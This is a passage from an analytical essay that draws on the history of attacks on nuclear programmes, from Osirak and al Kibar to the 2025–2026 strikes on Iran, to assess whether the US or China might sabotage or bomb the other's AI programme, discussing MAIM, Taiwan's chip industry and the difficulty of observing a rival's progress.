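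Truman's government also thought it had more time. In mid-1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. Some Americans still called for an attack in the 1950s, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which surveys attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941.

President Kennedy took the idea of a preventive attack more seriously when China was building its bomb. His advisers considered using small nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy Chinese facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that China would use a small arsenal mainly to deter attacks on itself, and that September President Johnson decided against an unprovoked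 strike. China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China had used enriched uranium, so a strike on the plutonium plants might not have stopped the test.

The Soviet Union considered a similar attack on China in 1969, when the two countries' troops were fighting on their border and China already had a small nuclear arsenal. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. The United States made clear that it opposed this, China agreed to talks, and no attack followed. This is the closest any government is known to have come to a preventive strike on a nuclear-armed great power.

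In 1994 North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for five or six bombs from its Yongbyon reactor. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said the government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". American commanders expected a war to cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and helped arrange a deal that froze the reactor for eight years. North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium instead and tested its first bomb in 2006, but few air strikes have delayed a nuclear programme for as long as that deal did.

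Poorer countries have also come close to attacking. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the attack would quite possibly have started a war between India and Pakistan. Indian officials also feared that other countries would condemn India.

### Attacks that governments carried out

Israel tried other methods before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. It urged France to stop supplying the reactor, and many historians think Israeli agents blew up reactor parts at a French port in 1979 and killed a leading scientist in the Iraqi programme in 1980. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would soon have several bombs and use them on Israel. He ordered the air strike even though the heads of Mossad and military intelligence opposed it. Israel struck before the reactor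 had fuel so that the bombing would not spread radiation.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed it and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. The reactor was under international inspection and French engineers worked there, so making plutonium in secret would have been hard. After the raid, Iraq began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. American aircraft bombed many of the programme's sites during the 1991 Gulf War but missed several that the United States didn't know about.

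Israel's bombing of Syria's reactor at al Kibar in September 2007 is the clearest success. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help, and it was not yet running when Israel found it. The CIA was sure it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, since no one had found a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel asked President Bush to bomb it, but he refused. He thought the mission would be easy but that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it alone and said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Few governments condemned the raid, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

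### The strikes on Iran

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, but they also thought it had stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Israel believed parts of this work had continued in secret. Attacking had also become less dangerous, because Israel had weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah the year before. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in, hitting the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

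Officials disagreed widely about the delay. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the first American intelligence estimate, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects later ones:

| Who made the estimate | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | A few months |
| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Months until Iran could enrich uranium again |
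| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" |

American agencies later settled on an estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, according to Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters. The earlier estimate was three to six months, so the strikes added three to nine months. The actual delay is already longer, because Iran doesn't seem to be trying to build one. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no repairs at the bombed sites, as NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports.

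The strikes also left other governments knowing much less about the programme. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day before June 2025. They now can't find the highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

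The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration gave both preventive and preemptive reasons. Officials said the attack was necessary to set back Iran's nuclear programme, or to stop an Iranian missile attack before it came. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the United States had to act because Israel was about to strike and Iran would have retaliated against Americans. A government can have several reasons for an attack, which makes it hard to count preventive wars.

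By early March the attackers, apparently Israel, had struck four nuclear sites, according to *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To End Tehran's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) by FDD, a think tank that favours the strikes. But the campaign mostly targeted conventional forces, and after two months Slattery and colleagues reported that the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. The remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Israel has also killed many of Iran's nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

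An April truce collapsed in July, when the United States resumed its blockade of Iranian ports, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed in early December, and that the British navy had counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its forces were much weaker than its attackers', but it could still make the war very expensive.

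### Which programmes do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They compared these pairs of countries with others and found that attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two wanted different things in foreign policy.

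The coefficient for earlier fighting was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers as Fuhrmann and Kreps. A result this large would rarely occur by chance, but there are too few attacks to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect could be moderate or very large.

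In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that the risks of military retaliation and international condemnation did not deter attackers. This seems to conflict with the American decisions about China and North Korea, in which the expected consequences of a war mattered a great deal. Both could be true, since a risk can decide a particular case without showing up as a pattern across all of them. The study provides little evidence about nuclear retaliation, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

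By these criteria, a Chinese AI programme would be a likely target. China and the United States fought each other in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and the two governments disagree about Taiwan and many other issues. An American programme would fit them less well, since Fuhrmann found that every country attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic. That may be partly because most democracies that wanted a bomb were American allies or had no enemy strong enough to attack them.

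*Unfair Fights*, a study of states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons, finds that the risk of attack is greatest when a dominant country faces a weak but rising rival. The risk is lower between near-equals because a war would be more destructive and its result harder to predict. Israel's raids and the American strikes on Iran fit this pattern. The United States and China are much closer to equal, so the study suggests a lower risk for them than Copeland's theory does.

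*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a mathematical model to explain why states sometimes attack weapons programmes that don't exist. In the model, a country chooses whether to invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the choice perfectly, there is no war, because the country knows that investing would provoke an attack. If the rival can't see it, the country may be tempted to build the weapons in secret. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States did so in 2003, when it invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that Iraq had abandoned years before.

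The larger the shift in power a government fears, the less evidence it needs to justify an attack. Suppose a preventive war would certainly work but do the government 10 units of harm, while a rival's successful secret programme would do it 30. War is then worthwhile if the chance that the programme exists is above one in three. If the programme would do 300 units of harm, a chance above one in thirty is enough. A government that believed AGI would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage might therefore attack on much weaker evidence than Kennedy had about China. AI companies announce most of their models, which helps rivals judge their progress, but they also keep their best ones private for months.

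### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Great powers have also gone to war because they expected to become weaker. In the spring of 1914 the head of the German army, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. Yet Germany waited until the assassination of the Austrian heir in June started a crisis. Historians still disagree about whether its leaders wanted a European war or were gambling that Russia would back down.

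Japan's case is closer to a dispute over export controls. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon cut off its oil supply. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for about two years. Its navy was about 70 percent as large as the American navy, but Japanese planners expected that ratio to fall to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944 as the United States finished the ships it was building.

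Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse, so they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. They hoped early victories would persuade the United States to compromise. Restrictions meant to weaken a rival without fighting can therefore lead even a much weaker rival to attack. But American limits on chip sales are far less severe. Japan's fleet would have stopped moving without oil, whereas China still has a large economy, a growing military and AI models only months behind the best American ones.

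### How often do rising powers and ruling powers fight?

The best-known count comes from the Belfer Center, which lists twelve wars in sixteen rivalries. The political scientist Graham Allison made it famous in *Destined for War*. Few specialists would take it literally as a 75 percent chance of war between the United States and China. In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania (2021) argues that the count has unclear definitions, ignores other causes of war and depends on a biased selection of cases. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania notes that Allison acknowledges the data set may be too small for statistics.

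Researchers at New York University tried to replicate the count and found that the project had never formally defined a "rising" or a "ruling" power. Where historians disagreed about a case, it relied on a single multivolume history. The list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs in the 1600s but leaves out Prussia's challenge to Austria (RSIS 2019). The Prussian challenge also ended in war, so omitting it lowered the share of rivalries that did. But peaceful rivalries are easier to overlook, and adding twelve of them would lower the share from 75 to 43 percent. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes the project as unfinished and invites suggestions for more cases.

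Even if the 75 percent figure were right, it would be the chance of war over an entire rivalry, and many of the rivalries lasted for decades. If each lasted 50 years and war was equally likely at any time, the chance of war in any five-year period would be about 13 percent. The list has only two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of Germany after reunification, and neither led to war.

The political scientist Steve Chan worries that such counts could be self-fulfilling if leaders come to believe that any shift in power is dangerous. In *Roundtable XII-2*, a review of Chan's argument, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) mostly share his doubts about Allison's count, though some of them think he is too hard on the older academic research on power shifts.

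### How well does this record fit AI?

Both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons, while almost every country whose nuclear programme has come under attack had none. The exceptions were failed wartime attacks, such as Iraq's missile fire towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991. Governments have also mainly attacked programmes that depended on one or two buildings. Iraq and Syria each had one essential reactor, and even Iran had only a few major sites. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, which the other could not destroy without nuclear weapons.

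An attacker also has to choose when to strike. Israel could aim to bomb Osirak before it had fuel, but Mazarr sees no similar threshold for AI, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no government will face an obvious last chance to attack. A fast intelligence explosion, however, could create one. The most successful attacks on nuclear programmes came long before the target could have built a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and the least evidence. An equally early attack on an AI programme would hit data centres that mostly serve ordinary businesses.

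Commercial use might not protect those data centres. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power station at Bushehr that a West German company had been building. A 1977 treaty specifically restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, but data centres have only the general protection that the laws of war give civilian property. Several commercial data centres in the Gulf have already been attacked. However, destroying a country's AI industry would damage its economy much more than destroying one research reactor, so the victim would have a stronger reason to retaliate.

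How often states attack depends mainly on what counts as an attack. Lists of countries that have seriously tried to build nuclear weapons usually have 15 to 20 names. Other countries bombed three of these programmes (Iraq's, Syria's and Iran's) outside an existing war, which is 15 to 20 percent. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that states had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes, or about half. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* covers attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes and sabotage. Attacks have become more frequent.

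The Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes are the best comparison for an AI race between great powers, and no one attacked either of them. Two cases are far too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each had faced a 50 percent chance of attack, there would have been a one in four chance that both escaped. The discussions inside the American government are better evidence, because officials rejected an attack even when the Soviet Union had no bomb and China had no way to hit the United States with one. An American or Chinese leader today would have much more to fear from retaliation. The nuclear record therefore suggests that bombing a rival's AI programme is unlikely, unless leaders come to fear AGI far more than their predecessors feared the bomb. The chance is probably much lower than the 15 to 20 percent for nuclear programmes as a whole. The record is much less reassuring about covert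 sabotage and attacks on researchers, which states have used often.

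## Which country is more likely to attack, the one behind or the one ahead?

A country that is behind in AI might attack to stop its rival from reaching AGI first, while one that already has AGI might attack to remain the only one. Most writing about the danger is about the country behind, but the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash think the country ahead is somewhat more likely to attack, though they consider an attack by either unlikely.

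### Why the country behind might attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence also gives China a reason to attack the United States. People who want to race believe that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, including a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If that is true of China's government, it will see an American project close to success as a threat to China's survival. It would have to act before the Americans finished, because afterwards it could no longer deter them.

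Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race. They think China might instead try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would also want to avoid a wider war. They call such an attack preemptive, although it would usually be preventive.

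The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. It could also try to hide its progress, though Katzke and Futerman doubt this would work because China could watch the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. The remaining possibility is that China doesn't risk an attack because it thinks it has a good chance of winning the race. That requires a very close race, in which neither country would have time to spare for safety. Chinese models are only months behind, so China may be in roughly this position now.

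Better security could make an attack more likely. Preventing Chinese spies from stealing the research would protect the United States' lead, but it would leave China with fewer alternatives to force. Moving the work to a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, but with these numbers it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This result assumes that winning is almost as bad as losing. Katzke and Futerman think the winner might lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever controls the system.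 If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country should hold back only if it thought there was at least an even chance that its rival would too.

### Would a limited attack be worth the risk?

An attack would help China only if it were severe enough to remove the American lead but mild enough not to start a general war. Suppose China's leaders count a nuclear war as a loss of 100 and American domination as a loss of 60. Suppose they also think an attack has a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war and, if it doesn't, a 50 percent chance of stopping the American programme.

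If the rival's leaders are certain that the United States would otherwise dominate them, they lose 60 by waiting. Attacking is better because its expected loss is 44, of which 20 comes from the risk of nuclear war and 24 from the risk that the attack fails. If they see only a 50 percent chance of American domination, waiting is slightly better, with an expected loss of 30 against 32 for attacking. Attacking becomes the better choice when they put that chance above about 56 percent. If the attack has only a one in five chance of working without a nuclear war, the threshold rises to about 93 percent.

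IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects the strongest arguments on each side of this debate, first examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. It also cautions that treating each country as a single decision-maker is somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. China's leaders would have to guess what those companies would do with superintelligence, as well as what the American president would do.

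Russia might have a stronger motive to attack than China. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten sabotage if the United States approached superintelligence, and notes that Putin has little chance of reaching it first. Russia also has a much smaller AI industry to lose and about as many nuclear weapons as the United States. However, a successful Russian attack on American AI could leave China in the lead, so Russia would have to attack both countries or trust China more than it trusts the United States.

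### Why the country ahead might attack

Burdette and Demelash identify four things that affect whether a government attacks to prevent a shift in power: what kind of shift it expects, how well an attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable. They count extreme demands from a stronger rival as conflict. The risk is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to develop AGI to keep its lead.

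After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion but compares preventive attacks, which could include operations smaller than a war.

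Their four variables suggest why a country with AGI might be more willing to attack:

| | Country behind, before anyone has AGI | Country that already has AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Has to guess what AGI will do | Has seen what its own AGI can do |
| Chance that an attack works | Depends on existing weapons and spies | May have much better cyberweapons and intelligence |
| Cost of attacking | Faces retaliation from a rival that may soon have AGI | May think AGI will protect it from retaliation |
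| Expected conflict | May expect the leader to dominate it | May expect its rival to become a threat after catching up |

The earlier example of two states dividing a prize supports the same conclusion. When the states were evenly matched, a war that cost 4 or more was never worth starting. Suppose instead that AGI has raised the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent, and that this chance will fall back to 50 percent once the rival also has AGI. The leader then gains by attacking now unless war costs 8 or more. A country that is behind and expects its chance to fall from 50 to 10 percent faces an equally large shift, but it still won't attack if war costs 4 or more. The leader will accept a higher cost because it is more likely to win.

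Fear for survival, by contrast, gives the country behind more reason to attack. A leader that loses its monopoly may only return to equality with its rival, whereas the country behind may expect conquest or the overthrow of its government. It could therefore be willing to fight a war that the leader would consider too damaging. The example also assumes that the leader's advantage is temporary. If an intelligence explosion were steadily increasing its lead, the leader would do better to wait, as Copeland expects of any rising power.

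The nuclear record offers some support for Burdette and Demelash. In Iraq, Syria and Iran, the successful attackers were Israel and the United States, which had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep a weaker enemy from getting them. (Israel has never officially confirmed its arsenal.) But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union, and that case is a closer comparison for two great powers.

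A country with AGI might also attack for gain, even if it doesn't fear its rival. RAND lists six ways that AI might lead to war, drawn from an article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In one, AI gives a country such large military or economic advantages that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression. RAND lists preventive war separately. Burdette and colleagues say in the article's title that AI probably won't cause the next big war. RAND warned in an earlier paper that the periods before and after AGI appears could both be dangerous, partly because the new leader may face challenges to its dominance.

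The danger in all these cases depends on what leaders believe. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, warns in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that advisers who tell governments how powerful AGI could be might help them prepare, but might also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a country might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

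In 1962 the country that was ahead, the United States, risked war to stop the Soviet Union from placing missiles in Cuba. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and the missiles could have partly closed the gap. President Kennedy considered an air strike but chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader time to back down. Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. By one account, he later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two.

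The Cuban missile crisis shows that a leading power may accept a very large risk to protect its position, even when the danger is not immediate. It also shows that such a power may prefer a threat and a bargain to an attack. A bargain over AI could be harder to check. The United States could confirm from aerial photographs that the missiles had left Cuba, but a photograph of a data centre reveals little about the AI inside.

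### American plans for falling behind

The United States leads in AI, but Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, has written about what it should do if China overtook it. His report *Superpowers and AGI*, released in late August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, considers a "surprise technological breakthrough" that brings China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States.

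The country behind could steal the technology. Stokes thinks that China's alleged thefts would justify this, but warns that American intelligence agencies have not focused on stealing technology for decades. The country behind could also turn to sabotage, either by agents on site or by cyberattack. The report suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* explains that states already treat them to some extent as normal behaviour short of war.

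The last option is to bomb the data centres, possibly before China has AGI. The report, quoted in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, says this option "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". It also acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China never have.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was calling for preparations for an attack under certain conditions, but the headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes it sound as if he recommended carrying one out.

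*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the idea could become official American policy, noting that former senior officials had founded CNAS. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. The editorial suggests how Beijing might interpret American planning, though it is not a statement of Chinese military policy.

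William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might later use them would be the "height of recklessness". The website Futurism objected that AGI "remains a fantasy". TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres.

China could apply much of the report's reasoning to itself. The passage on sabotage refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", and for now the United States leads. If Chinese planners conclude that Washington would bomb their data centres to stay ahead, they have more reason to hide them, protect them and prepare to retaliate.

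### Taiwan

A country that is behind can also damage the leader's AI industry without attacking its territory. In March 2026, for example, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in two Gulf states during its war with the United States. China's best opportunity to do this would be in Taiwan, which makes most of the chips American AI companies use.

In 2019 Taiwan had about 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, and South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's share has fallen since, partly because TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, opened a factory in Arizona. But TSMC still makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, including those that Nvidia designs for AI.

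Taiwan is easy to cut off. It imports more than 95 percent of its energy and stores only about two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity. Its chip factories need constant power and imported chemicals and spare parts. A blockade is traditionally an act of war, but China claims the island as its own territory and could call one a customs inspection. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight.

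Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 20. Each year the Americans add 100 units, of which 90 come from Taiwan, and the Chinese add 20, of which 8 come from Taiwan. During a blockade of Taiwan, the Americans would add only 10 a year and the Chinese 12. The Americans' advantage would shrink from 5 times as much computing power as the Chinese to about 3.4 times after one year and 2.7 times after two.

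The Americans would still be well ahead, because their existing data centres would keep running. A blockade would therefore do little to stop a country six months from AGI. It would better suit a government that saw the danger several years in advance, but that government would also be less certain that AGI was coming.

China would pay heavily for it. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated how much output each economy would lose in the first year of a blockade or a war:

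| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12% | 40% |
| China | 9% | 17% |
| United States | 3% | 7% |
| World | 5% | 10% |

Economic damage might not be the worst result of a war over Taiwan. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, report that a Heritage Foundation exercise found that a conventional war there could lead to limited nuclear war. An exercise can show that this is possible but not how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war, even if neither government started the crisis because of AI.

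### Do Taiwan's chips deter a war?

Some people think Taiwan's chip industry protects it, because China would hesitate to attack a supplier it depends on and the United States would have a strong reason to defend one. This idea is known as the "silicon shield". In 2021 the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed strengthening the shield with a threat to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded.

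The expected economic losses may not deter China's leaders. Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* that sanctions alone are unlikely to deter China and would have to support diplomacy and a convincing military response. The loss of Taiwan's chips would be more certain than sanctions, since no foreign government would have to agree to impose it. But a government willing to lose 9 percent of its economy to gain control of Taiwan, or to slow American AI, might also accept a shortage of chips.

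American export controls may have weakened the shield. Since October 2022 they have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American efforts as an attempt to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it is already cut off from TSMC's best chips. In the example above, Chinese AI companies lose 8 units of computing power a year in a blockade. They would lose nothing if export controls had already stopped all sales from Taiwan, and 50 units a year if the United States had let them buy that many.

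If the controls help the United States get so far ahead that China no longer expects to catch up, they could also give China's leaders a stronger motive to act. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because American restrictions had convinced its leaders that waiting would only make their country weaker.

Relaxing export controls on AI chips would not clearly make Taiwan safer. More chips would help China improve its military AI, which could make an invasion more likely to succeed, and China could stockpile chips before it attacked. AI chips are also only a small part of what China would lose, since most of the damage in a blockade would come from lost trade and shortages of the ordinary chips used in phones, cars and machinery. Export controls probably weaken one of China's reasons not to attack, but the larger economic costs and the risk of war with the United States would remain.

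## Could sabotage or air strikes stop a rival's AI programme?

A blockade of Taiwan would take years to slow American AI by much, so a government that thought it had only months would have to attack the AI programme itself. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), think such attacks are feasible enough to deter a bid for dominance. Many of their critics expect that an attack would only delay the victim, which would then resume racing with more reason to be hostile to the attacker.

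### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence without trying to stop it, since the rival could dominate the others if the system obeyed orders and might endanger everyone if it didn't. They think the United States and China are already approaching a standoff similar to the nuclear one. They recommend that governments make this standoff safer instead of trying to escape it, though a person could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

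The standoff starts with each government spying on the other to learn what it is building. A worried government could then secretly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The other country could back down at any step.

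In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics and argue that AI programmes are vulnerable. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most companies is lax, and the chips come from a fragile supply chain. A company could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money it would rather spend on staying ahead.

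Several measures are supposed to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying them, because a rival might attack sooner if it thought it was losing its chance to stop a project. Eventually they would inspect each other's data centres.

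Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state stops a rival's dangerous AI project before it is finished, so the threat can work even if the rival never learns who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In most cases, though, it would be prevention, because preemption means acting against an imminent attack.

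### Seeing what a rival is building

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China can't see each other's progress well enough for sabotage or air strikes to work. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm leaves few visible signs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which needed much less money and equipment than the leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

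Arnold also worries that progress might come in bursts that end before a spy can report them, and that monitoring could itself cause a crisis, because spying to judge a project looks the same as spying to copy it. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites, and that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, which should make them easier to find, but that it will also try to hide its strengths and weaknesses.

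A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or see one that isn't there. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American officials conclude that the country is pulling ahead and order sabotage.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. An intelligence agency has a 90 percent chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about each ordinary one. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so each alarm has only a 32 percent chance of being right. As in the earlier example of secret weapons programmes, a government that fears a programme enough may attack on a one-in-thirty chance. Such a government would act on every alarm here, and about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

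Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections. The first point is fair. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, identifies a problem with the second. A government can't convincingly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. To get them, it might have to threaten unrelated targets, which the other country would treat as blackmail.

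### Choosing when to act

Even a government with good intelligence would have to decide which development justified an attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which appeared soon after MAIM was published, gave the lack of an obvious threshold as one of its main objections to MAIM. Mazarr has since repeated the paper's warning that two countries watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

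In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast gradual progress in AI with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. If the share of AI research done by AI rises from half to nine-tenths and then to nearly all, there may be no single week in which a rival could say that something had changed.

Hendrycks and Khoja set their threshold at a huge number of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy, which they would treat as intolerable and distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as a threshold, but they don't think deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. Oscar Delaney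 of IAPS similarly says that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that Russia is probably more careful as a result.

These examples only partly support the case for ambiguity. If the grid goes down or a jet crosses a border, both governments know it happened and are uncertain only about the response. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether humans still do the last tenth of a company's research, and the company itself may not be sure. So the two governments could agree on the rule and still disagree about whether anyone had broken it.

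### How much time would an attack buy?

Wildeford and Delaney expect the victim of an attack to replace its data centres, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites, some underground. MIRI notes that developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice the damage from a cyberattack and go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

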